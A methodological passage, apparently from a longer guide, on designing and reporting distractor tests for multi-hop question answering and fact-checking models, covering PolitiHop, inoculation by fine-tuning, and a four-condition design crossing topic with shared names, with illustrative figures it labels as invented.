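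This supports the suspicion that the swap in PolitiHop makes distractors easier by changing their topic. The evidence is limited, though. Meng and colleagues tested only cases in which the model had answered the full question correctly but failed one of its two parts, and these may be unusually fragile. The on-topic distractors may also have shared more names with the evidence.

Position is another possible cause of a fall in score. Meng and colleagues found that putting the second document before the first also lowered the score. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that Ministral-8B's performance fell by 7.69% when distractors accompanied evidence at the beginning of the input, and by 11.04% when the evidence moved to the middle. If a test adds distractors in front of the evidence, the fall may therefore come from the evidence's position rather than the distractors' content. The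 same paper reports that one model, Qwen3-8B in its "thinking" mode, seemed to do better with distractors, perhaps because they prompted it to check its answer more carefully.

Extra length can't explain the fall in score that Bhuiya and colleagues found, because their false paragraphs averaged 81 words and the paragraphs these replaced averaged 96.

A fall in score is stronger evidence that a model relies on names if the same fall would be rare in a model that doesn't. The figures below are invented and assume a 50% chance, before the test, that the model relies on names.

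| | Test without controls | Test with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fall if the model relies on names | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a fall if it doesn't | 40% | 10% |
| Probability of reliance after a fall | 67% | 89% |
| Probability of reliance after no fall | 25% | 18% |

Controls make a fall in score much more informative, but they help less when the score doesn't fall. A more sensitive test is needed to make that result informative. If a model that relied on names had a 98% chance of failing the controlled test, a pass would cut the probability that the model relies on names to about 2%. That would be strong evidence against reliance on names, but the model might still use some other shortcut.

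### Gaps in training data and weaknesses of models

A fall that names did cause can still have two very different origins. The model may be unable to handle such distractors, or it may never have had a reason to learn how. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They take a model trained on the original data, train it a little further on a few examples from the challenge set, and test it again on both kinds of data. They distinguish three outcomes:

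- The model recovers on the challenge set and keeps its original score. The training data probably had a gap that a few examples could fill.
- Neither score changes. The model probably has a weakness that brief exposure can't correct.
- The original score falls, whether or not the challenge score improves. The two datasets probably reward different behaviour.

They found all three with older models. Some of the challenge sets come from natural language inference, and the last is Jia and Liang's reading test.

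| Challenge set | What it changes | Challenge score after fine-tuning | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | adds "and true is true" to a sentence | recovers | holds |
| Spelling errors | misspells words | hardly changes | holds |
| Numerical reasoning | uses sentences about quantities | recovers | falls |
| AddSent distractors | adds a sentence with a rival answer | recovers about 60% of the loss | falls |

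After training on 100 examples, equal to less than 0.03% of its original training data, one model regained more than 90% of the score it had lost on the word-overlap test. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the model anything about meaning. They probably taught it to ignore a phrase it had rarely encountered.

Recovery can also come from a new shortcut. The same model needed only 100 examples to recover on numerical reasoning, but Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could correctly label more than 80% of that set. For example, sentences with "more than" or "less than" nearly always had the same label. On the reading test, models could learn to ignore the last sentence, because it was always the distractor.

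Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, make this objection in general terms. A model that recovers may have learned the challenge set instead of the skill it is supposed to test, so they vary the training and test examples separately. For example, a model might learn that "3 apples" implies "more than 2 apples", then be tested on numbers from a different range. BERT generalised poorly from one range to another, which a single challenge set could have hidden.

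An unchanged score is also hard to interpret, since another way of training might have worked. Lee and colleagues trained the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on a separate collection of questions with distractors. On MuSiQue with hard negatives, ordinary fine-tuning changed its score from 8.1 to 7.1, while reinforcement learning on the same collection raised it to 34.3. Liu and colleagues' method differs in that it takes the training examples from the challenge set, but the result still shows that a model that doesn't improve after fine-tuning may still be able to learn.

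Inoculation would be hard to interpret on PolitiHop. Transformer-XH already selected evidence better after the swap, so the only loss to recover is ten verdicts, which may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also warn that a challenge set dominated by one label can just teach a model to give that label. In PolitiHop's training articles, 72% of the claims are false.

Training on the entity-overlap set made the model better at selecting evidence. Researchers could test this improvement more strictly by following the approach of Rozen and colleagues. They could train the model with name-sharing distractors on other topics, then test it with name-sharing distractors on the claim's own topic. If the improvement disappeared, the model had probably learned to recognise a change of topic.

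### Crossing topic with names

To measure the effect of names, an experiment has to vary them while keeping the topic constant. The smallest design that does this has four conditions. The table shows this design for the claim about 20 million converts, whose evidence mentions Facebook but not Twitter. The sentences and the evidence F1 scores are invented.

| | Shares a name with the evidence | Shares no name with the evidence |
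|---|---|---|
| Same topic | "Facebook removed posts that sold fake coronavirus tests." Score: 58 | "Twitter removed posts that sold fake coronavirus tests." Score: 61 |
| Other topic | "Facebook removed advertisements for stolen bicycles." Score: 64 | "Twitter removed advertisements for stolen bicycles." Score: 70 |

Shared names lower the score in both rows, by 3 points when the distractors are on the same topic as the claim and by 6 points when they are on a different topic.

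The comparison in PolitiHop would not show this. The even split contains sentences on the same topic, some with a shared name and some without, so its score would probably lie between 58 and 61. The entity-overlap set corresponds to the condition with shared names and a different topic, which scores 64. A researcher would therefore see a gain of 3 to 6 points on the entity-overlap set and might conclude that shared names do no harm.

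The four scores can separate the effects. If *y* is the score in each condition, then

effect of names = ½ [(*y*(same, shared) − *y*(same, unshared)) + (*y*(other, shared) − *y*(other, unshared))] = ½ (−3 − 6) = −4.5

effect of changing topic = ½ [(64 − 58) + (70 − 61)] = 7.5

The two-set comparison shows a gain because changing the topic helps more than sharing names hurts. Shared names also lower the score by 3 points more when the distractors are on another topic than when they are on the same one. This may be because a shared name connects the evidence to an off-topic sentence that would otherwise lack a connection to it.

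That 3-point difference is harder to measure than the average effect of names. Its standard error is twice as large if the four scores have equal and independent errors. Using the same claims in all four conditions would usually reduce both standard errors, because the claims' difficulty would then affect every condition alike.

All four groups of distractors should come from outside the claim's own article, so that a change of source isn't mistaken for a change of topic. Their sentences should also be similar in length, number of names and position in the input. Replacing only the name, as in the table, achieves most of this, though some replacements will make a sentence odd or false. People should check the distractors on the same topic especially closely, because these are the most likely to bear on the claim.

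For verdicts, researchers could add the distractors without removing anything. All four inputs would then grow by about the same amount, so a general sensitivity to added text should affect them equally.

### What to report

Researchers who publish a test of this kind should give readers enough detail to check the premises of the argument:

- **How they built the distractors.** This includes the program that found the names, the rule for a match, the way it drew sentences and the share of names in common before and after the swap.
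- **How many distractors people checked and rejected.** Without this number, readers can't tell how many errors might be reasonable answers to faulty items.
- **Which controls they used.** The minimum is a set of distractors without the cue, matched for topic and length.
- **What simple programs score.** A program that always gives the most common verdict and one that selects sentences by name show how much of the result needs no reasoning.
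- **Verdicts and evidence separately.** On PolitiHop, one got worse while the other improved.
- **How individual answers changed.** The numbers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right allow a paired test.
- **How much the result varies.** Measuring this takes several training runs and several draws of distractors.

*XHotpotQA* (2026), a set of multi-hop questions across languages, illustrates the last point. One of its comparisons groups questions by which of two documents is in a different language from the question. It reports the size of both groups (193 and 197 questions), labels the comparison exploratory and notes that the groups are neither balanced nor paired. The difference in F1 was 15.0 points for Qwen2 72B (95% interval 6.9 to 23.1) and 6.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B (−2.3 to 14.5). The second interval includes zero, so the Llama result is compatible with no difference.

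The conclusion should describe the comparison that was made. For PolitiHop, it could say that Transformer-XH selected evidence more precisely but got ten fewer of 200 verdicts right when the original non-evidence sentences were replaced with sentences that share a name with the evidence but come from other articles. Calling the model "robust to shared names" attributes the result to names alone, although the source of the sentences changed too.
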